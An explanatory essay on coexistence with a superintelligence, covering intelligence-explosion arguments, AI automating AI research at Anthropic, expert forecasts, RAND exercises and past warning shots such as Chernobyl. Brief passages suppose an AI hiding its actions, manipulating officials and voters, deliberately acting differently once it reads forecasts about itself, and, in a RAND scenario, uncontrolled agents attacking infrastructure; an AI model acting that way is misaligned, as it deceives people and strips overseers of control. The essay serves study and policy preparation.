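# Could humans coexist with a superintelligence? Unpredictable reactions, human control and the case for preparing

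## What would it mean to coexist with a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would surpass the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at bargaining, so the prospect raises questions about power as well as technology. No such system exists as of December 2026.

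Coexisting with a superintelligence would mean that both it and humans continue to exist over the long term. Human extinction would rule this out, as would permanently switching off every superintelligence. A peaceful decade that ended in catastrophe would not count either.

Alignment and control are easy to confuse. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals give weight to what people want or need. Control is people's lasting ability to correct, restrict or shut down an AI against its preference. An AI that is indifferent to people but runs on computers its operators can always switch off is under control but unaligned, while an AI that cares about people but that nobody can correct, restrict or shut down is aligned but not under control.

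Current practice shows a limited form of control. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. This screening restricts today's agents, but it would amount to full control only if it kept working once agents were far more capable than the people and software checking them.

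### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

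The process is explosive because each generation takes less time to design than the one before. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, the successor works twice as fast and takes one year, and the next takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, however many generations follow. Physical limits would end the series at some point, though possibly far above human ability.

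Good's reasoning does not by itself establish that the waits between improvements shrink, because improvements may get harder to find as designers get cleverer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with the photocopier. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved time for researchers, including the Xerox engineers working on the next photocopier. Photocopiers therefore technically helped to improve photocopiers, but the effect died out almost at once.

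Whether AI goes the same way depends on how much improvement a given amount of research produces. One measure of this, *r*, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, with computing power held fixed. Suppose AI does the research, and the pace of research rises in proportion to the software's efficiency. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency then takes about 70% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, the pace holds steady. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows. Past estimates of *r* for several kinds of software are generally above 1. On that basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds to a self-sustaining feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI software without any more chips.

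### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work at the research organisation Forethought, expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years. They think such a fast transition is much more likely than the even odds on the loop would suggest, because their estimate depends mostly on factors other than software improving itself.

Their argument starts from how much faster AI research capacity is growing than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year worldwide. In early 2025, when they wrote, the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and the computing power available for running finished models was growing 2.5-fold a year. If gains in training can go towards running more copies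 of an equally able model, these trends together multiply the research that AI could do by at least 25 each year. This growth matters little while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job, but it matters a great deal once AI reaches parity, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work that human researchers do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then sketch two versions of the decade after parity. Only the aggressive one includes a software feedback loop.

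| Growth per year | Early 2025 | Conservative decade | Aggressive decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5x | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| Total AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| Human researchers | 1.04x | 1.04x | 1.04x |

They use a standard equation from growth economics to relate research effort to technological progress. If *A* is the level of technology and *S* is the amount of research effort, technology grows at the rate α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>, where α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows at 4% a year, the equation gives a steady rate of technological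 growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

For progress at ten times that speed, effort must jump about 21.5-fold immediately, then grow 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty. Over a decade, that is roughly a 600-fold increase. In the conservative column, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. Even after diminishing returns, that yields over three hundred years of progress at the old rate. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires AI that can stand in for researchers, more chips to run it on, and algorithms that keep improving, even if a little more slowly than in 2025, but it does not require Good's loop.

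The estimate is weakest where research depends on physical work. Extra researchers can't make a drug trial run much faster, and a million theorists sharing one microscope would soon run out of useful work. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if others lag, that simulation can replace some experiments, and that the remaining experiments would be planned with much more thought. But they also try a more pessimistic equation, in which extra researchers help less and less because the remaining tasks have to be done one after another. Ten million times the effort then yields growth of about 20% a year, compared with the 15% they require in that version. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once they add back the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The estimate is therefore firmer for software research than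 for medicine or materials. It also covers only discoveries, not how quickly firms and governments put them to use.

People would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

### AI research by AI in late 2026

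The industry calls the closed loop, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor with no human help, recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says the company had not reached it and shows which parts of the work AI had taken over. In one recurring test, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude made it about three times faster. By April 2026, a newer model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

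The results were different for choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked Claude to suggest a next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred, the improvement is more useful than the 64% figure, which is little evidence of who has better judgement overall.

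In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, collaborated on more than 90% of it, and was fully autonomous in none. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, put the February share at under 1% and described the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. Because Claude was rating its own contribution, 26% is best taken as a rough figure, but a steady bias in the ratings would not produce so steep a rise in six months.

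Outside evidence came in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported METR's finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Faster progress alone does not show that AI is improving AI. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and credited reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Such a change need not involve AI improving AI. At Anthropic, METR could confidently exclude growth in training compute as the cause, and its researchers'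 best guess was that AI's own help explained most of the speed-up. They also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

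Five days later, METR's estimate moved the best-known forecast in the field, which comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones and work with the best humans alone. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is just short of superintelligence, which has to beat the experts by a wide margin.

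The evidence makes an early intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but leaves its date uncertain by years. The group's views have changed a lot in a short time. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues then took METR's report to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own models had put the chance of that at under 4%. They name the report as their biggest source, so their forecast and METR's finding are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and METR would not have been surprised by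 a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Simpler extrapolations that the group ran alongside its main model mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The forecasts assume that nobody chooses to slow down, but some of the people who could slow down have begun to discuss it. Writing on 4 December as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that because alignment is uncertain, developers have an obligation to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

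### Four grades of coexistence

"Living alongside a superintelligence" could describe a zoo or a golden age. Four grades keep the possibilities apart:

1. Survival: people persist, in whatever condition.
2. No loss: people are no worse off than they were before AI.
3. Gain: people are better off than they were before AI.
4. A say: people are better off and also keep real influence over their own future.

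Each grade includes the ones before it, and an outcome meets a grade only if it does so for people in general, not just for the owners of the machines.

Suppose that a superintelligence runs the world economy and pays every household an income. If the income keeps people fed but buys only half of what they could afford before AI, the outcome passes the survival grade but fails the no-loss grade. If it maintains their old standard of living, the outcome passes no loss but fails gain. If everyone becomes ten times richer and most diseases are cured, it passes gain too. But suppose the superintelligence then plans to flood an inhabited valley for a reservoir, almost everyone objects, and no vote, lawsuit or strike can change the plan. This loss of people's ability to shape their own future is usually called disempowerment, and it can happen without violence. Some people would choose a poorer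 life with a say over a richer one without it, which is a reason to keep the third and fourth grades separate.

Which grade people reach depends on three separate questions. How would governments, companies, courts, armies and the public respond to a sudden change in AI? Could people keep control of something far more intelligent than themselves? If they could not, what would make peace last between such unequal parties? Answering one question leaves the others open. A government might respond to an intelligence explosion within days and find that nobody has a working method of control. A few people might keep control and leave everyone else without a say. An AI beyond anyone's control might still leave people in peace, either because its goals give weight to them or because it would lose something by fighting.

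## Can anyone know how institutions would react?

People who fear an intelligence explosion and people who welcome one often agree that nobody can know how governments, companies, courts, armies and the public would react to it. If so, a confident forecast that institutions will fail is worth no more than a confident forecast that they will cope. But this view combines three claims, and they may not all be true:

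1. Nobody can predict what a mind far smarter than any human would do.
2. Nobody can predict what human institutions would do.
3. Nobody can predict how the smarter mind and the institutions would affect each other.

### Predicting a smarter mind

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the classic argument that superhuman minds are unpredictable. He compared their arrival to the edge of a black hole, past which familiar rules stop working. According to ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, he thought these minds would be as unknowable to people as human civilisation is to a goldfish.

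Predicting exactly what a superintelligence will do takes a superintelligence, for the same reason that anyone who could work out every move a better chess player was about to make would be just as good a player. But a beginner who can't guess any of a grandmaster's moves can still safely bet that the grandmaster will win, because the beginner knows that she is trying to win and is good at chess. If nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, the safe predictions are mostly physical ones, such as that it will need energy and hardware.

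Vinge's argument also leaves out the period in which institutions would first react. Early in an intelligence explosion, AI would be roughly as capable as the people who do AI research. Governments would react to company announcements, accidents, job losses and one another, all of which is still human behaviour. Vinge thought that people could not prevent the singularity but could influence how it began, because "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things".

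### The record of political forecasting

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years checking how well experts predict what human institutions will do. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. Collins's review of Tetlock's book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that the experts did badly, that other people did worse, and that simple algorithms beat the experts. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes a line from this research saying that, five years ahead, most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps".

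The success of algorithms that predict elections by extending past results is little help with AI, because there are no past results for an intelligence explosion.

Other results are more encouraging. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, choosing slow-moving matters to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A small, secretive group usually decides whether a country builds a bomb, so the nuclear result suggests that expertise can help predict even secretive decisions. Outsiders can also forecast well without secret information. Tetlock and Gardner, in *Superforecasting*, describe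 forecasters who did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data.

Little is known about how accurate forecasts are over decades. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to mark right or wrong. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant statistics. The record shows that political forecasting is difficult and gets less accurate further into the future, but that skill makes a difference.

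### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast about people can affect what they do because they can read it, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A prediction is self-defeating if it turns out false because people believed it, as when a government believes a forecast of disaster, takes precautions and prevents the disaster.

A forecast that people react to can sometimes still be accurate, if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 60% if nobody forecasts one, and that for every ten percentage points a trusted forecaster announces, people take precautions that lower the chance by five points. A forecast of 60% would then lower the chance to 30% and be wrong, while a forecast of 40% would lower it to 40% and be right.

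That solution requires people to react gradually. Suppose instead that one president alone decides how to respond. If the public forecast of disaster is 50% or more, she will order precautions that cut the chance to 10%. If the forecast is lower, she will do nothing and the chance will stay at 60%. No public forecast can then be right, although a forecaster who knew how she would decide could still write down a correct one and keep it secret.

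Warnings about AI already get reactions of this sort. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a short statement by AI researchers and executives about the risk of human extinction. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that leading public figures responded immediately, including the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who treated the statement as the united view of experts even though they were deeply divided.

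The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in 2016 that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avert a disaster. He called this sleepwalk bias, because such forecasts assume people will sleepwalk into danger. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental collapse and the exhaustion of natural resources. Many people also expected computers that stored years as two digits to fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thought most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

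Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. The other is that forecasters confuse predictions, which somebody would bet on, with warnings about what will happen unless people act. Someone who reads warnings as predictions will expect more disasters than occur.

Critics answered with disasters that people saw coming but failed to stop, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. They also questioned some of the successes. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but only after several close calls, and the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union surprised almost everyone. Luck may explain the Cold War's peaceful end just as well as foresight does. A list of averted disasters is also a biased sample, because only survivors can compile it. A proper test would need a representative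 set of past warnings and their outcomes, which nobody in the exchange had.

Schubert's claim was more modest than some people who replied to it assumed. He accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and thought this more likely when they cannot see a danger in time or cannot do much about it once they do. A fast intelligence explosion could meet both conditions, so the bias he described is a weaker reason for optimism about AI than about a slow oil shortage.

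Conditional forecasts remedy both problems. A forecast such as "If governments do nothing, the chance of disaster is 60%, and if they require safety tests, it is 10%" can be correct whatever governments decide. It also separates the warning from a prediction of what will happen. Malthus said that food would run out if population grew without limit, but people have remembered this as an unconditional prediction of famine. However, conditional forecasts leave out how likely governments are to require the tests.

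Some forecasters already give conditional estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Some forecasters commented that smaller disasters would probably prompt protective rules before anything so large could happen. The 5% therefore combines a judgement about the danger with a judgement about the reaction. Asking separately about worlds with and without those rules would show whether the experts disagree about the danger or about the reaction.

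### Why a sudden change in AI is a hard case

Crowds are often easier to predict than individuals. If 10,000 firms each toss a coin to decide whether to adopt a safety rule, the share that adopts it will almost certainly fall between 48% and 52%. If a single president tosses a coin to decide for all of them, either every firm adopts the rule or none does. In an intelligence explosion, a few political leaders and company heads might make most of the important early decisions, and their personal beliefs could matter as much as any general trend.

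Secrecy makes those few people harder to predict, because outsiders have to guess what they know before guessing what they will do. Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the US National Cyber Director had told the federal body that tests AI models to stop publishing its evaluations. Companies also keep information secret, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

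There is also no close precedent. Chernobyl and the ozone treaty each resemble part of the problem, but neither required institutions to deal with something that could make its own plans.

Lack of time may be the biggest difficulty. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported the panel's warning that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Short timescales also make forecasting harder. Institutions often get their first response to a crisis wrong and improve it later, so a forecaster with a long horizon can ignore the early mistakes and predict where everyone's interests will eventually lead. If a crisis is over in weeks, the first response may be the only one that counts, and first responses depend heavily on who is making the decisions at the time.

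### What recent panels expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world of 2035 and published the results in July 2026. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. But they split almost evenly, 46% to 54%, on whether the most advanced AI would stay in a few hands or spread to dozens of countries and groups.

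Experts can agree and still be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists familiar problems with expert surveys: the wording of a question affects the answers, the people who agree to take part may not be typical, and a number mentioned early pulls later estimates towards it. Experts also disagree a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Someone who relied on a single expert would therefore miss much of the uncertainty, even after taking that expert's doubts into account.

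One forecast about institutions has already been partly tested. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected early action saw new EU powers, due in August, as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a long wait thought companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how a product is used rather than its release.

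Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Two events cannot refute a forecast of 25%, and a request is arguably not a restriction. But the panel predicted the general kind of reaction much better than its timing, and the forecasters who expected early action expected it from the EU rather than the US.

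Other panels have tried to forecast what the US government would do about far more capable AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They considered an AI that makes AI research ten times faster, and assumed that it would first appear in the United States by 2035. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports that, on average, they put the chance of a government-led project building it at 34%. A project counted as government-led if officials decided when training started and stopped and the government acquired the finished model.

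The Swift Centre, a forecasting group, asked its panel whether a deliberate slowdown would delay AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The pooled estimate was a 19% chance of a delay of at least a year, Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The panel split over whether US government orders would cause a delay of at least a month, with four forecasters putting the chance at 25% to 30% and four at 55% to 70%. The four with lower estimates tended to expect such AI soonest, which would leave the government less time to act. Estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because the forecasters disagreed about how quickly China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too. New evidence about China could narrow these specific disagreements.

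### What officials do in exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants respond to an invented crisis and the organisers record what they decide. RAND, an American research organisation, has built a series of these exercises around the arrival of advanced AI. By October 2025 it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, and participants had played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours, according to Girven, writing for RAND.

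*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

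Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

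In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. These policies were incompatible, because a country can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

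The groups also agreed on a lot. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and doubted that the government could. Once they knew about the AI agents, every group wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also thought that cooperation with other countries was vital. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

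A second scenario, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, involved a race instead of an attack. Players first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach human-level general AI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first to develop the technology would gain an advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing normal government procedure.

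These results are weak evidence of what real officials would do, and Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". The players had two hours, no preparation and nothing at stake. RAND asked for only light role-play, so they did not have to imitate the people who hold these posts. They chose from options the organisers had prepared, and the organisers adjusted those options and the scenario between runs. Two thirds of the players in the cyberattack scenario were analysts, and RAND had selected many of the officials for their work on AI or interest in it. Everyone played the American side, so nobody had to deal with a Chinese government that made its own choices.

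The exercises are better evidence about what a reaction would depend on. Different groups kept asking who was responsible, how much time was left, and whether China or the AI was the greater threat. A forecaster who knew how a real government would answer those questions could predict a fair amount about what it would do next. In a real crisis, though, the answers might come late or be wrong.

### Would institutions set the pace?

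All this assumes that a sudden change in AI would force society to react suddenly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon it transforms society. AI might find promising drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials could still take years. They call the belief that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles by itself technological determinism, and attribute it to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics.

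*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Good test results are therefore a poor guide to how soon hospitals can safely rely on a system.

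If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the reaction to AI would be easier to forecast. Laws, professional standards and working habits would change over years, through procedures that people have studied for decades, and institutions would have time to correct their first mistakes. The future would still not be fully predictable, because Kapoor and colleagues also think institutions need serious reform, and whether reform happens is a political question of the kind Tetlock's experts found hard to forecast.

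The argument is more convincing for the spread of AI through society than for emergency decisions. A president can restrict a model without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. A company that automates its own research has to change only one organisation, and it has a strong incentive to do so quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but doubt that it is close. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic does not settle whether automated research is close, because it covered only tasks that a computer can check. Institutions probably have years to adjust if AI remains poor at open-ended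 research, but if it becomes good at it soon, the most important decisions could come before most institutions have changed at all.

### How far "unknowable" holds

Institutions and a superintelligence are harder to forecast together than separately, because each would keep changing the other. Early government decisions would influence what kind of AI was built and how much control people kept over it. That AI could then influence later decisions by advising officials, persuading voters or hiding what it was doing. It could also read people's forecasts of its behaviour and deliberately act differently. Once officials relied on AI for most of what they knew, predicting the officials would largely mean predicting the AI, and Vinge's argument would apply to both.

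The claim that nobody can know how institutions would react becomes more plausible the further an intelligence explosion goes. It is too strong at the beginning, when people are still making the decisions and AI is not yet far ahead of them. Forecasters can then say something useful about which reactions are likely and what would make them more likely. For instance, tough restrictions are probably more likely after a serious accident than before one, and a government that blames a rival country will act very differently from one that blames a machine. Forecasters cannot reliably say who will decide, on what day or with which legal power, and those details could change the outcome in a fast crisis.

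## When have past warnings led to action?

Governments are more likely to restrict a technology after a serious accident, but how far they go depends partly on what they had prepared. Nuclear power, the ozone layer and pandemics have all produced warning events, often called "warning shots" in writing about AI. These are incidents or demonstrations that make a larger future danger clear without being the catastrophe itself. One of these events led to two treaties within five months, but others led to much less.

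### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in a 1984 book about how the US federal government decides what to work on. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes how he thought problems, solutions and politics develop separately, in what he called streams, rather than in a sequence where a government notices a problem, officials draw up options and a politician picks the best one. Attention can jump to a new problem overnight, but solutions take far longer, because specialists have to work out whether an idea is feasible, what it would cost and whether politicians and the public would accept it. Politics changes with elections, interest groups and the national mood.

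Major change happens when the three streams meet, which means that people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and those in power have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity, and most windows close unused. Attention fades faster than anyone can write a good law, so the solution usually has to exist before a shock draws attention to the problem. Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Kingdon also thought that even a major event would not hold attention for long unless it reinforced a worry people already had.

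Kingdon's account is easier to apply to the past than to the future, since it does not specify how long a window lasts or how ready a solution has to be. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count over 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book, but note complaints that researchers use his terms without agreeing on what they mean. Still, his account clearly implies that two similar shocks can have very different results if only one occurs when a solution is ready and governments are willing to act. Two nuclear accidents come close to testing this.

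### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and one of the plant's two reactors partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of extra radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

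The United States reformed nuclear safety quickly after Three Mile Island, although the accident had hurt nobody. The industry founded its own safety body within nine months, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency plans, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The NRC already existed under a 1974 law, and its resident inspector programme dated from 1977. But the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first.

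No treaty followed. The usual explanation is that the harm stayed inside the United States and the accident exposed no gap in international law. But according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, staff at the agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, thought that a country with less nuclear experience would urgently need foreign help after such an accident. They drew up recommendations on notifying other countries promptly and on helping one another. The agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, proposed turning both into treaties, but its board of member governments decided that guidelines were enough. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had attention and a solution was available, but political support was missing.

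On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government took more than two days to disclose the accident. The IAEA's board decided on a response on 21 May, according to the agency's records. In July and August, experts drafted treaties on the two subjects Eklund had proposed, early notification and emergency assistance. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty took effect a month later and the assistance treaty in February 1987. The notification treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

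The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the notification treaty was based on guidelines the IAEA had published in 1984, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft. The drafters therefore took five months to finish work that had begun after Three Mile Island.

Governments also moved fast because they asked little of one another. A country has to report an accident only if radiation is likely to cross a border and affect another country's safety, and the duty does not cover nuclear weapons. The conference set aside a Dutch appeal for countries to report every accident that led to emergency measures outside a plant. Neither treaty sets rules for building or running reactors safely. The IAEA already had detailed safety codes, but governments refused to make them binding in 1974 and again during the 1980s.

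Governments also adopted the treaties before experts had agreed on what caused the accident. Experts at first put most of the blame on the plant's operators, and the IAEA's safety advisers didn't revise their report to put more weight on the reactor's design until 1992. To agree on warnings and aid, governments needed to know where the radiation had come from, but not exactly why the reactor had exploded. Rules for preventing another accident would have depended much more on knowing the cause.

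Before the Chernobyl disaster, accidents had revealed major weaknesses in the same type of reactor. Fischer describes one at Leningrad in 1975 and one at another Chernobyl unit in 1982. In 1983, engineers at a Lithuanian plant discovered the control rod fault that later contributed to the disaster. The Soviet authorities knew about the design defects but did little or nothing to correct them.

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl. By then the IAEA, both treaties and decades of shared expertise were in place, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One possible reason is that the 1986 treaties had already filled the most obvious gaps. Another is that Fukushima did much less harm abroad. It is unclear from this case which mattered more.

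### The ozone hole

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone high above Antarctica in early spring had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

The British discovery came midway through a long effort. Two chemists had worked out in 1974 how CFCs might destroy ozone. By 1977 there was a world plan of action, and Congress had allowed the US government to regulate suspect chemicals without conclusive proof. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the diplomacy, dates the UN negotiating group to 1981 and the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, 28 countries agreed on a framework convention. According to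 EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the convention empowered the UN's environment programme to begin talks on limits.

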